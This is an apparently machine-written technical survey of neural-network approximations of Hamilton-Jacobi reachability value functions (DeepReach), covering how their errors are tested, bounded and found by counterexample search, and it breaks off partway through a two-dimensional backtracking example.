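# Finding and Correcting Errors in Neural Reachability Value Functions by Counterexample Search and Adaptive Sampling

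## How a neural network learns which states are safe

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a control theory method for finding the starting conditions from which a controller can keep a machine out of danger, regardless of wind, other traffic or errors in the model. Engineers have applied it to aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and the flight of small drones. It produces a function that assigns each state of the machine a number whose sign indicates whether the state is safe. Computing this function directly becomes impractical beyond about six state variables, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it. The networks make errors, and an error at a single state can cause a crash. One family of methods therefore searches a trained network for states where it is wrong, moves the training samples towards them and trains the network again.

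### A game between control and disturbance

The machine's motion follows a differential equation, $\dot{x} = f(x,u,d)$. The state $x$ contains the quantities that determine this motion, such as position, heading and speed. The control $u$ is the bounded input set by the machine's controller. The disturbance $d$ covers every other bounded influence, such as gusts, modelling error or another pilot. Much of the literature tests its methods on Air3D, a problem in which one aircraft pursues another in two dimensions, both at the same constant speed. Its state consists of the relative position $(x_1,x_2)$ and the relative heading $x_3$. The control is the evader's turn rate, and the disturbance is the pursuer's.

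The failure set contains the states that already count as failures, which here are collisions. A margin function $l(x)$ is zero or negative inside this set and positive outside it, and usually equals the signed distance from the set's edge. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) uses a collision radius of 0.25 m for Air3D, so $l(x)=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}-0.25$.

A positive margin now is no promise about the next second. At the speeds Bansal and Tomlin chose (0.75 m/s, with turn rates of at most 3 radians per second), two aircraft that are 0.30 m apart and nose to nose close the last 5 cm in a thirtieth of a second. In that time the evader can turn by about six degrees. The value function takes such futures into account:

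$$V(x,t)=\inf_{d}\,\sup_{u}\,\min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l(x(\tau)).$$

The value at state $x$ and time $t$ is the smallest margin that occurs before the horizon $T$ when the controller steers to make that margin as large as possible and the disturbance acts to make it as small as possible. The order of play favours the disturbance because it may respond to the controller's present input, though not to future ones, as Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Real gusts don't react to a pilot, but one of the possible gusts will happen to be the worst.

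If $V(x,t)\le 0$, the disturbance can force the machine from state $x$ into the failure set at some moment within the horizon. Such states form the backward reachable tube, and the remaining states, where $V(x,t)>0$, form the safe set.

### The equation behind the value function

The value function solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality,

$$\min\Big\{\partial_t V + H,\;\; l(x)-V\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=l(x),$$

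$$H=\max_{u}\min_{d}\;\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d).$$

Since the smaller of the two terms equals zero, neither may be negative, and at least one must vanish at every state and time.

The value is a minimum over the coming trajectory, which includes the present moment, so it cannot exceed the present margin. The term $l-V$ enforces this. The term $\partial_t V+H$ is the rate at which the value changes along a trajectory when both players play optimally. It cannot be negative because the remaining window shrinks as time passes, and a minimum over a shorter window can only stay the same or rise. The rate must be exactly zero while the closest approach still lies ahead and $V$ is below $l$, but it may be positive once the closest approach is the present moment and $V$ equals $l$.

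The terminal condition $V(x,T)=l(x)$ means that when no time is left, only the present margin matters. It also rules out false solutions such as any constant at or below the lowest value of $l$, which satisfies the inequality but gives a controller no information.

Value functions generally have kinks, where the gradient does not exist. "Solution" here means the viscosity solution, a generalised notion that identifies the correct function among those that satisfy the equation almost everywhere.

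The classical solvers store $V$ on a grid of states and march backward in time from $T$. They converge to the true solution as the grid becomes finer, and for small systems they remain the standard reference for checking a network. They become impractical for larger systems because the number of nodes grows as $(1/\Delta x)^n$ for spacing $\Delta x$ and $n$ state variables. Finer grids also require shorter time steps. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, solved a five-dimensional model of a car on a race track with a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 nodes, about 159 million, and put the practical limit at six dimensions. With 100 nodes per axis, Air3D needs a million nodes, while three aircraft in absolute coordinates have nine state variables and would need $10^{18}$.

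### Training without labels

DeepReach, the method that Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2020, replaces the grid with a network $V_\theta(x,t)$ that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Nobody has correct values to train it on in high dimension, so the equation itself serves as the teacher. Automatic differentiation gives the derivatives of the network, and these go into the left-hand side of the variational inequality:

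$$r_\theta(x,t)=\min\Big\{\partial_t V_\theta + H_\theta,\;\; l(x)-V_\theta\Big\}.$$

This residual would be zero everywhere for the true value function. Training lowers the sum of two terms. The first is the average of $|r_\theta|$ over a random batch of collocation points (sampled pairs of state and time). The second is a weight $\lambda$ times the average of $|V_\theta(x,T)-l(x)|$, and it pulls the network towards the terminal condition. Some later solvers square the residual instead of taking its absolute value, including the one in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026).

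For Air3D, Bansal and Tomlin drew 65,000 states uniformly at random in each iteration. They trained the network on only the terminal condition for the first 10,000 iterations, then steadily extended the sampled time interval backward from $T$ over the next 100,000. This curriculum suits the equation because the value at any moment depends on the value a moment later. The network had three layers of 512 units with sine activations. Sine activations matter because the loss contains derivatives, and the common ReLU activation makes a network's first derivative piecewise constant. After 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, the learned tube differed from the true one by 0.43% in volume.

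The weight $\lambda$ proved a weak point. If the two parts of the loss are out of balance, the network can get the shape of the obstacles wrong at time $T$ and then carry that mistake backward through the whole horizon. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the second part of the loss by writing

$$V_\theta(x,t)=l(x)+(T-t)\,O_\theta(x,t),$$

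where $O_\theta$ is the raw output of the network. At $t=T$ the second term vanishes and the terminal condition holds exactly, whatever the weights. For a bicycle-like robot among cluttered obstacles, the share of the state space that they could recover as safe, after a statistical correction for network error, rose from 41.4% to 61.1%. For a group of aircraft it rose from 62.3% to 68.6%. Much later work adopts this form.

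### Small on average, large somewhere

A safety claim must hold at every state, but the loss is an average, so it can be small even when the error is large in a small region. In a nine-dimensional problem, for example, a cube that spans a tenth of each axis fills one billionth of the state space. A residual of 1 throughout the cube would add only $10^{-9}$ to the average, and a run of 100,000 iterations with 65,000 uniform points each would place six or seven points inside the cube in total.

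*Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a class of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations in $n$ dimensions, the one-player relatives of the equation above. It proves by construction that a function can meet the terminal condition exactly and have an arbitrarily small average residual, yet lie arbitrarily far from the true solution. The construction works when the average uses a power $p$ of the residual with $p\le n/4$, so it covers the usual squared loss from eight dimensions upward. The theorem is a strong warning for DeepReach, but it does not apply directly because the equations studied contain a random-noise term that the reachability inequality lacks.

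Bounds on the largest residual do control the error. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, worked with a closely related form of the equation and derived that if the terminal error stays below $\varepsilon_1$ and the residual below $\varepsilon_2$ at every state and time, then

$$|V_\theta(x,t)-V(x,t)|\le \varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\,(T-t).$$

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proved that DeepReach converges uniformly to the true value function if the maximum loss goes to zero and the equation has a smooth solution. Requiring a smooth solution is a strong condition because kinks are common. Hofgard also plotted the errors of a published DeepReach model for Air3D. Even after 100,000 epochs of training, the learned tube was visibly wrong where the two aircraft face each other.

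### Two kinds of mistake and what they cost

A false-safe state is an unsafe state to which the network gives a positive value. A false-alarm state is a safe state to which it gives a value of zero or less. These errors have different consequences in a least-restrictive safety filter, which lets an ordinary controller control the machine as long as $V_\theta>0$. When the value reaches zero, the filter takes over and applies the control that maximises $H$, which steers the machine up the gradient of $V_\theta$ and away from danger. At a false-safe state, the filter leaves the ordinary controller in charge even though the worst disturbance can already force a failure. At a false-alarm state, the filter takes over unnecessarily, and a large region of such states keeps the machine out of space it could have used.

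*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on Air3D, using DeepReach in its exact-terminal form. The network gave a positive value to 0.22% of the unsafe states and a non-positive value to 0.59% of the safe ones. It was then used as a filter on trajectories from 400 starting states per training run, all verified as safe, against a pursuer that always turns towards the evader. Without the filter, 17.8% of the trajectories ended in a collision. With it, 4.6% did, where a correct value function would in principle have allowed none. Rare errors can cause this many collisions because the filter intervenes only at the learned boundary, so endangered trajectories reach the states where a small error in $V_\theta$ decides the outcome. Errors in the gradient can also cause collisions, because the filter uses the gradient to choose the evasive turn. On a 13-dimensional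 quadrotor, the same kind of filter lowered collisions only from 8.5% to 8.1%, though a collision may have been unavoidable from some of those starting states.

The training loss uses an absolute or squared residual, which ignores sign, so it does not favor underestimating safety over the more dangerous mistake of overestimating it. In the same experiments, the learned value was above the true one at about a third of the states in Air3D and about half in Air6D, which poses the same encounter in absolute coordinates. Lowering every value does not solve the problem. In one ablation, Givens and colleagues obtained a network that marked every state as unsafe. It had no false-safe states, but 34.8% of its runs ended in collision, roughly double the rate with no filter, probably because the filter was always steering by a gradient that no longer pointed away from danger.

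Readers comparing papers have to check the sign convention, because reversing it turns each false-safe state into a false alarm. Below, $V\le 0$ means unsafe, and results from papers with other conventions are converted to match. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the opposite sign, so its safe region is where the value is zero or negative. The tutorial by Wang and colleagues counts $V=0$ as safe and measures time as time remaining, which puts a minus sign before the time derivative. Givens and colleagues also use time remaining but write the inequality with a maximum, which flips the sign of the residual. The dangerous residuals, which push the learned value too high, are therefore positive in their paper and negative here. They call false-safe states "false negatives", a term whose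 meaning depends on whether "positive" means safe or unsafe.

### The refinement loop

Refinement starts from a network that has already trained on uniform points and reached a low average loss. It then repeats four steps.

1. Test. Choose a condition that the true value function meets everywhere and that one can check without knowing the true value. A residual near zero is one such condition.
2. Search. Look for counterexamples, meaning states, or states and times, at which the network fails the test.
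3. Resample. Draw new collocation points near the counterexamples, or more densely wherever the test gives poor results, in place of a uniform draw.
4. Retrain. Continue gradient descent on the new points, then return to the test, because all states share the same weights and a repair at one of them changes the value at others.

Published methods differ mainly in how much effort they put into each step. Solanki and colleagues search with a solver that either returns a point where the residual exceeds the bound or proves that no such point exists, and they sample new training data close to each point it returns. Yang and colleagues use a verifier that finds only one counterexample per call, and a newly trained network usually has a great many. They therefore begin with a search that needs less computation and finds counterexamples in batches, retrain on those until the search finds hardly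 any, and then start the verifier.

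## Tests that reveal a wrong value, and what each one misses

The refinement loop starts by testing the learned value function. Published methods use four tests: the residual of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a pair of conditions on a single time step, a simulated trajectory and, for systems with few state variables, a solution computed on a grid.

A problem with one state variable lets us hold these checks against an exact answer. In example A the state is a point on a line. There is no control, and the disturbance moves the point at a speed of up to 1, so $\dot{x}=d$ with $|d|\le 1$. The failure set is the interval from −1 to 1, which gives the margin $l(x)=|x|-1$. The worst disturbance pushes the point straight towards the origin. With $s=T-t$ time units left, the true value is $V=\max(|x|-s,\,0)-1$, and the unsafe region extends to $|x|=1+s$. Suppose that a network has learned the right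 shape but a front that moves too slowly, at speed 0.9:

$$V_\theta=\max(|x|-0.9s,\;0)-1.$$

With 2 time units left, the true unsafe region ends at $|x|=3$ and the learned one at 2.8. The states in between are false-safe and make up 4% of the interval [−5, 5].

### The residual

Computing the residual $r_\theta=\min\{\partial_t V_\theta+H_\theta,\;l-V_\theta\}$ at a given state and time requires only the network and its derivatives there, with no simulation. When the inputs enter the dynamics linearly and have fixed bounds, the best control and the worst disturbance in $H_\theta$ have closed forms. Training already evaluates the residual at tens of thousands of points per iteration, so using it as a test adds almost no computation.

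In example A, the learned value rises at a rate of 0.9 as time passes, while the worst disturbance lowers it at a rate of 1. The residual is therefore −0.1, which has the dangerous sign. But it is the same at $x=2.9$, which is false-safe, and at $x=4.9$, which the network correctly classifies as safe. It is also the same with 2 time units left, when the learned front is off by 0.2, and with 0.01 left, when the front is off by 0.001. Searching for the largest residuals would therefore not distinguish the false-safe strip from most of the rest of the interval.

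Checking only at samples also leaves the points between them unchecked. Givens and colleagues drew 200,000 states and times, ranked the dangerous violations from smallest to largest, and took the one at rank 198,137 as their bound. A standard statistical argument gives 99.9% confidence that the violation stays below this bound on 99% of the sampled domain. For DeepReach, the bound was 0.018 on Air3D and 0.231 on a 13-dimensional quadrotor. The other 1% of the domain may contain violations of any size.

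Closing the gaps requires a solver that checks all points at once, which is slow. Solanki and colleagues ran one on a network with 16 hidden units for a system with two state variables. In one case it found a point above the bound within 22 seconds. In another it took 5,537 seconds to prove that there was no such point.

Even a residual of zero only shows that the network solves the equation in the loss, and that may not be quite the equation for safety. Yang and colleagues train on a discounted equation because repeated updates of it converge from any starting point. In the sign convention used here it reads

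$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,l(x)+\gamma\min\{l(x),\,V(x')\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The part of $l$ outside the minimum pulls the value up whenever danger lies ahead, so an exact solution of this equation can still call unsafe states safe.

### One-step conditions

Yang and colleagues therefore verify the safe set and leave the values alone. Their two conditions for a system under a fixed controller $\pi$ are, after conversion,

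$$V_\theta(x)>0\;\Rightarrow\; l(x)>0,\qquad\quad V_\theta(x)>0\;\Rightarrow\; V_\theta(f_\pi(x))>0,$$

where $f_\pi(x)$ is the state one time step later. A state that the network calls safe must not already be a failure, and the network must also call its successor safe. If both conditions hold at every state, safety follows by induction: a trajectory that starts in the learned safe set is still there after one step, hence after two, and none of the states it visits is a failure. A check at one state takes two evaluations of the network and one step of the dynamics, with no derivatives. Yang and colleagues consider an infinite horizon and no disturbance. With a disturbance, the successor has to pass for every value of $d$, and with a finite horizon the second evaluation uses the later time.

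Both conditions apply only where $V_\theta(x)>0$, so they don't test states that the network classifies as unsafe. They therefore miss safe states misclassified as unsafe, and a network that classifies every state as unsafe passes. Yang and colleagues state that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an exact value function. When they trained on violations, the safe set tended to shrink, and in some cases it disappeared.

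The other weakness is that a violation may not occur at the false-safe state itself. The induction needs the conditions to hold everywhere, so a pass at a single state is little evidence that the state is safe. In example A, with 2 time units left and steps of 0.05, the false-safe state $x=2.9$ passes because its worst successor is 2.85 and the learned front has by then retreated to 2.755. The point passes the first 19 checks and fails the twentieth, when it crosses the learned front at $x=1.9$ with one time unit left. The states that fail immediately lie within 0.005 of the learned front and fill 0.1% of the interval, one fortieth of the false-safe region.

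### Rollouts under the learned controller

A rollout simulates a trajectory to its end, applying the control that maximises $H_\theta$ at each moment. It records the smallest margin $J$ along the way and compares it with the value $V_\theta$ predicted at the start. In steps of 0.02 seconds, a three-second rollout evaluates the network's gradient 150 times, so it takes far more computation than a residual, but the number of evaluations does not grow with the number of state variables. The rollout also gives a margin in metres, while a residual measures how far $V_\theta$ is from satisfying an equation.

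For systems without a disturbance, a safe rollout proves its starting state safe, apart from simulation error. This is because the true value is the best margin that any controller can achieve, and the learned controller $\pi_\theta$ is one of the candidates, so $J_{\pi_\theta}(x,t)\le V(x,t)$. A failed rollout doesn't prove its starting state unsafe, since a better controller might have stayed safe. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) bases a correction on this inequality. The method searches for the largest learned value among the states from which the learned controller fails, and accepts as safe only those states with a higher learned value.

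Finding this threshold exactly would require a rollout from every state. Lin and Bansal instead draw 75,683 random states above the current threshold, raise the threshold to the highest value among the states that failed, and repeat until a whole batch is safe. At that point, at most 0.1% of the remaining set is unsafe, with a confidence of $1-10^{-16}$. They tried this with a deliberately undertrained network for a car that must avoid a circle of radius 0.25 m. The threshold was 0.37, which is larger than the obstacle's radius. The failures clustered near one heading, but the correction discarded states at every heading. When they sorted the states into ten groups by a rough prediction of the error and corrected each group separately, the recovered safe set grew by 35%.

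With a single threshold, one outlier can be enough to discard a large part of the safe set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore accept $k$ failures among $N$ rollouts. With confidence $1-\beta$, the unsafe share of the learned safe set is at most $\epsilon$ if

$$\Pr[K_\epsilon\le k]\le\beta,$$

where $K_\epsilon$ is the number of failures in $N$ independent draws that each fail with probability $\epsilon$.

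For three cars with nine state variables in total, lowering the assured safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81. The guarantee applies to a share of the volume and does not show where the remaining unsafe states are.

A disturbance undermines the whole argument. For the fixed controller $\pi_\theta$, two inequalities hold:

$$\min_d J(\pi_\theta,d)\le V,\qquad\quad \min_d J(\pi_\theta,d)\le J(\pi_\theta,\hat d),$$

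where $\hat d$ is the disturbance in the simulation. A positive number on the left would prove safety. The simulator supplies only $J(\pi_\theta,\hat d)$, which can be higher than that number by any amount, and higher than $V$ as well. In practice $\hat d$ often comes from the gradient of the very network under test, so an error in the gradient can weaken the attack at the same states where it makes the value wrong. Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work in 2022.

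In Example A, the network predicts a value of 0.1 at $x=2.9$ with 2 time units left. A rollout with the disturbance at full strength drives the point to 0.9, where the margin is −0.1, which reveals the exact error of 0.2. With the disturbance at half strength, the point only reaches 1.9, and the false-safe state easily passes the test.

*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens et al., 2025) measures how much the choice of pursuer matters in a chase between two wheeled robots, a problem small enough to solve on a grid. The paper reports 100 chases from starting states with a grid value between 0 and 0.1, from which a perfect evader would always escape. A pursuer driven by plain DeepReach caught the plain DeepReach evader in 45% of the runs, while a pursuer driven by the grid solution caught it in 71%. The paper's own evader, trained with additional data from simulated games, lost 1% of the runs to the DeepReach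 pursuer and 17% to the grid pursuer, so testing it against only the DeepReach pursuer would have missed nearly all of its failures.

### Comparison with a grid solution

The most direct test subtracts a grid solution from the learned value, $V_\theta(x_i,t)-V_{\text{grid}}(x_i,t)$, at each node $x_i$. It gives the size and sign of the error and exposes both false-safe and false-alarm states, which none of the other tests does on its own. Because it needs a grid solution, it works only for small systems, where a network is hardly needed.

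Symmetry sometimes allows a smaller grid. In Air6D only the relative position and heading of the two aircraft matter, so Givens and colleagues could convert 395,678 random states to relative coordinates and look up their true values in the three-dimensional solution. They had no reference solution for their nine- and 13-dimensional systems.

The grid solution used as the reference also contains errors. In the chases simulated by Teoh and colleagues, the grid pursuer caught the grid evader in 10 of the 100 runs, although the grid solution marked every start as safe. The starts were close to the boundary, so the likely causes are the grid spacing and the simulation's time steps. Solanki and colleagues point out that even high-order grid schemes lose accuracy at kinks, and that it is hard to predict how fine a grid has to be.

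Errors in the reference grid matter more as the networks improve. Givens and colleagues compared their Air3D networks with a grid of 81³ nodes, about 531,000. The true tube fills 8.6% of the state space, or about 46,000 cells. DeepReach's false-safe rate of 0.22% of the unsafe states amounts to about 100 cells, while the tube's surface passes through several thousand. An error of a few hundredths of a cell in where the grid places that surface could account for a discrepancy of the same size.

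### From a bounded residual to a bounded error

In a large system, then, the residual is the one quantity that can be checked cheaply at any state and against any disturbance, and a bound on it does limit the value error. Solanki and colleagues use the form

$$\rho_\theta=\partial_t V_\theta+\min\{0,\,H_\theta\},$$

which is also zero for the true value function. Here the value can never fall as time passes, so $V\le l$ follows from the terminal condition and needs no term of its own.

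Suppose that $|V_\theta(x,T)-l(x)|\le\varepsilon_1$ at every state and $|\rho_\theta|\le\varepsilon_2$ at every state and time. Lower the network's output by the most that these errors could add up to:

$$W(x,t)=V_\theta(x,t)-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2(T-t).$$

The subtracted amount does not depend on $x$, so the gradient and $H$ stay the same. It shrinks as time passes, which adds $\varepsilon_2$ to the time derivative. Hence

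$$\partial_t W+\min\{0,\,H_W\}=\rho_\theta+\varepsilon_2\ge 0,\qquad W(x,T)\le l(x).$$

A function with these two properties is a subsolution, and by the comparison principle a subsolution never exceeds the true solution. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives the general theorem, which also covers functions with kinks. For a smooth $W$, the inequality above implies both $\partial_t W\ge 0$ and $\partial_t W+H_W\ge 0$.

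- Because $\partial_t W\ge 0$, the value of $W$ at any state and time is at most its terminal value at that state, and therefore at most the margin $l$ there.
- Because $\partial_t W+H_W\ge 0$, a controller that maximises $H_W$ keeps $W$ from falling along the trajectory, whatever the disturbance does.

Along a trajectory from $(x,t)$, every later margin therefore satisfies $l(x(\tau))\ge W(x(\tau),\tau)\ge W(x,t)$. This controller guarantees a smallest margin of at least $W(x,t)$, and the true value is at least what any controller guarantees, so $V\ge W$. Adding the same amount to $V_\theta$ instead of subtracting it gives a function that never falls below $V$. Together, these lower and upper bounds give the result of Solanki and colleagues that the value error is at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2(T-t)$.

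The value error in Example A equals this bound. The terminal error is zero, the residual has magnitude 0.1, and after 2 time units the value error is 0.2 at every state with $|x|\ge 2$. We can also read the learned function as the exact solution of a problem in which the disturbance reaches a speed of only 0.9. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves that if one Hamiltonian is nowhere larger than another, its value function is nowhere larger either. Underestimating the disturbance raises the Hamiltonian and therefore the learned value.

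Excluding false-safe states takes only half of the argument. Givens and colleagues assume that the terminal condition holds exactly, that $V_\theta\le l$, and that $\partial_t V_\theta+H_\theta\ge-\delta$ everywhere. Then

$$V_\theta(x,t)\le V(x,t)+\delta(T-t).$$

If the horizon runs from 0 to $T$, an unsafe state can have a learned value of at most $\delta T$, so raising the filter's threshold from 0 to $\delta T$ removes every false-safe state. This one-sided bound does not limit how far the network may underrate safety. The bound also assumes $V_\theta\le l$, which plain DeepReach does not enforce. If the network can exceed $l$ by up to $\delta$, the threshold has to rise to $\delta(T+1)$. With the sampled bound of 0.018, this correction expanded DeepReach's unsafe region on Air3D to 11.6% of the state space, while the true figure is 8.6%. The sampled bound holds on only 99% of the domain,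 so even the larger region is not proven to contain every unsafe state.

The factor $T-t$ makes the bound useless over an infinite horizon. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, studies this case for the Lyapunov equation, whose solution integrates a running cost along a trajectory that settles to rest. The value error is exactly the residual integrated along that trajectory. Liu constructs a residual that stays below any chosen limit at every state but still produces an infinite error. To get a finite error, Liu requires the residual to shrink in proportion to the running cost as the system comes to rest.

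### Where the equation fails and where the answer is wrong

If errors accumulate along trajectories, a residual in one place can spoil the value in another. Example B shows how far this can go. The point moves as before, but the margin is now $l(x)=|x|+0.5$, so every state is safe and the true value is $V=\max(|x|-s,\,0)+0.5$. The learned function is

$$V_\theta=\sqrt{x^2+\delta^2}+0.5-s,\qquad \delta=0.001.$$

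The learned value function matches the terminal condition to within 0.001. With 2 time units left, its residual is $1-|x|/\sqrt{x^2+\delta^2}$, which is close to zero except very near the origin. The residual exceeds 0.5 only where $|x|<\delta/\sqrt{3}\approx 0.0006$, or about 0.01% of [−5, 5], so a batch of 65,000 uniform points at that time would place only seven or eight there. Yet the learned value is negative for practically all $|x|$ below 1.5, which is a false alarm on 30% of the interval.

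| On [−5, 5] with 2 time units left | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the residual | 0.064 | 0.0002 |
| Largest residual | 0.1 | 1 |
| Largest value error | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Misjudged states | 4%, false-safe | 30%, false alarms |

The average residual in example B is about 300 times smaller than in example A, but the largest value error is ten times larger. The two-sided bound still holds, since a largest residual of 1 over 2 time units allows an error of up to 2.001. But a residual bound that covers only 99% of the states would be badly misleading, because the residual stays below 0.0002 outside $|x|<0.05$, and putting that figure into the formula would suggest a value error of 0.0014.

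On the trajectory from $x=1.4$, the error builds up at the origin. The worst disturbance brings the point there in 1.4 time units and holds it there for the remaining 0.6. On the way in, $\partial_t V_\theta+H_\theta$ is almost exactly zero. At the origin it is 1, because the learned function keeps subtracting margin after the disturbance can no longer reduce it. Over 0.6 time units this adds up to 0.6, which is the value error at the start, where the network gives −0.1 and the true value is 0.5. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) applies the same reasoning to overestimates. If a learned value is too high by $b$, the violations along the trajectory must add up to at least $b$. In example A, they accumulate at a steady rate of 0.1.

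Making $\delta$ smaller makes example B harder to detect. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the learned function approaches $|x|+0.5-s$, which satisfies the equation at every state except the origin but is just as wrong. Bokanowski, Esteve-Yagüe and Tsai (2026), in *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations*, warn that a nonlinear equation of this type can have several solutions with zero residual almost everywhere, so a low loss may not lead to the viscosity solution. They replace the derivatives in the loss with differences between neighbouring points, using a scheme that converges to the viscosity solution as the spacing shrinks. For example B, a standard scheme of this kind with a spacing of 0.1 gives a residual above 0.5 wherever $|x|<0.075$. This region covers 1.5% of the interval, about 130 times the share with exact derivatives,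 so random sampling would find it easily.

Example B passes both one-step conditions at every state, since every state is safe. A rollout from $x=1.4$ exposes the error because it ends with a margin of at least 0.5, against a prediction of −0.1, but this test only works if rollouts are run from states predicted to be unsafe. Lin and Bansal's correction would miss the error because it looks for failed rollouts, and there are none in this example.

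The location of a wrong answer is therefore a poor guide to where the network needs more training points. At $x=1.4$ the residual is already below one millionth, so thousands of extra collocation points there would barely change the network. The points are needed at the origin, which the worst-case trajectory reaches later. In example A, by contrast, the network violates the equation across most of the interval, but its answers are wrong only in a narrow strip.

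## Searching for states where the learned value is wrong

Each of these tests checks one state at a time, so a refinement method also needs a way to choose which states to test. The simplest way is to draw them at random, and any more elaborate search has to be compared with random sampling to see whether it is worth the extra computation.

### Random search

Suppose that the states that fail a test fill a fraction $p$ of the state space. The probability that $N$ independent uniform samples all miss them is

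$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}.$$

A million uniform random samples have about a 37% chance of missing a region that fills one millionth of the space. For a 95% chance of hitting a region that fills a fraction $p$ of the space at least once, the number of samples $N$ has to be about $3/p$. That is three million samples for the region above, and three billion for a nine-dimensional cube that spans a tenth of each axis.

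The fraction $p$ depends on the test as well as the network. In example A, with 2 time units left, the states that fail the one-step condition fill 0.1% of the interval, so about 3,000 samples are needed for a 95% chance of finding one. A rollout with the disturbance at full strength can detect the error at any state in the false-safe strip, which fills 4% of the interval, so 74 samples give the same chance. But each rollout simulates 40 steps, so the 74 rollouts take 2,960 steps, almost the same amount of simulation as the one-step test.

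Random search needs no gradients and assumes nothing about the shape of the error region, but its theoretical guarantees tend to be asymptotic. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) studied the related problem of finding which states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. Their method randomly samples starting states, controls, parameters and disturbances, simulates each combination and takes the convex hull of the resulting states. They proved that this hull converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the number of samples goes to infinity, but with finitely many samples it can leave out reachable states. They also added an adversarial version that uses gradients to choose samples and speed up convergence.

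### Following the gradient of a violation

Automatic differentiation can give the gradient of a violation with respect to the state, just as it gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Let $g(x)$ measure the violation, for example the size of the residual at a fixed time. Projected gradient ascent starts from a random state and repeats

$$x\leftarrow \Pi\!\left(x+\beta\,\frac{\nabla g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}\right),$$

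where $\beta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any coordinate that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit.

Dividing by the length of the gradient keeps the search moving where the residual is almost flat. In example B, the residual has a sharp peak at the origin and is almost flat elsewhere. At $x=1.43$ its slope is only about $3\times10^{-7}$, so a step proportional to the slope would barely move. With the division, a search that starts there with steps of 0.1, and halves the step whenever the residual fails to grow, reaches the region where the residual exceeds 0.5 after 24 evaluations. Random sampling needs about 8,700 evaluations on average.

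In example A, the residual is constant across most of the interval, so its gradient there is zero and cannot guide the search towards the false-safe strip.

The one-step conditions come closer to the question of safety, but they complicate the search because they apply only inside the learned safe set. Yang and colleagues therefore solve two constrained problems, which in the sign convention used here are

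$$\min_x\; l(x)\quad\text{subject to } V_\theta(x)>0,$$

$$\min_x\; V_\theta(f_\pi(x))\quad\text{subject to } V_\theta(x)>0.$$

The search doesn't have to reach the minimum, because any state that satisfies the constraint and brings the objective to zero or below is a counterexample.

The search can use backtracking to stay inside the learned safe set. It tries a full step and, if the new state falls outside, repeatedly shrinks the step by a constant factor until the state lies inside. Clipping coordinates cannot enforce this constraint because the set's boundary is curved and generally non-convex.

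This method stalls near the boundary of the learned safe set. The state hardly changes over one short time step, so $V_\theta(f_\pi(x))$ and $V_\theta(x)$ have nearly the same gradient. The direction that lowers the successor's value fastest therefore points almost straight out of the set, perpendicular to its boundary. The same happens in the search for states that are already failures when the learned boundary is close to the edge of the failure set. In both searches, backtracking then shrinks the steps to almost zero.

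Counterexamples lie close to the boundary of the learned safe set, because only a state near the boundary can leave the set in one step. But they occupy only scattered stretches of it. A search that starts at random usually reaches the boundary somewhere else and gets stuck there, because plain backtracking can move towards the boundary but hardly along it.

### Boundary-guided backtracking

Yang and colleagues' solution is to turn the step as well as shorten it. Let $a$ be the unit vector along which the objective falls fastest, and $e$ the unit vector along which $V_\theta$ falls fastest, which points straight out of the learned safe set. The method constructs a third unit vector $b$:

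$$\hat b=(a\cdot e)\,a-e,\qquad b=\frac{\hat b}{\|\hat b\|}.$$

This vector is perpendicular to $a$, lies in the plane of $a$ and $e$, and makes an obtuse angle with $e$, so it leads away from the exit. The next state is

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\!\left(x_k+\beta\,\eta_l^{\,s}\big(\eta_a^{\,s}\,a+(1-\eta_a^{\,s})\,b\big)\right),$$

where $s$ is the smallest of the numbers 0, 1, 2, … for which the new state stays inside the learned safe set. At $s=0$ the search tries a full step along $a$. Each failed attempt shortens the step by the factor $\eta_l$ and turns it further towards $b$ by reducing the weight of $a$. Since $b$ is perpendicular to $a$, every attempted direction still lowers the objective, at least for small steps. Yang and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, $\eta_l=0.8$ and $\eta_a=0.5$, with up to 20 reductions.

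A two-dimensional example shows the difference. The learned boundary is a horizontal line with the learned safe set above it. The exit direction $e$ points straight down. The direction $a$ also points down but leans 5 degrees to the right, because a counterexample lies further right along the boundary. The search is 0.01 above the boundary.

Plain backtracking with the same step size and shrinking factor needs 11 reductions before its first step fits and 19 before its second. Even 20 reductions are not enough for a third, and by then it has moved a total of 0.0009 to the right. More reductions would hardly help, since a descent of 0.01 at this angle moves at most $0.01\times\tan 5°$ sideways.

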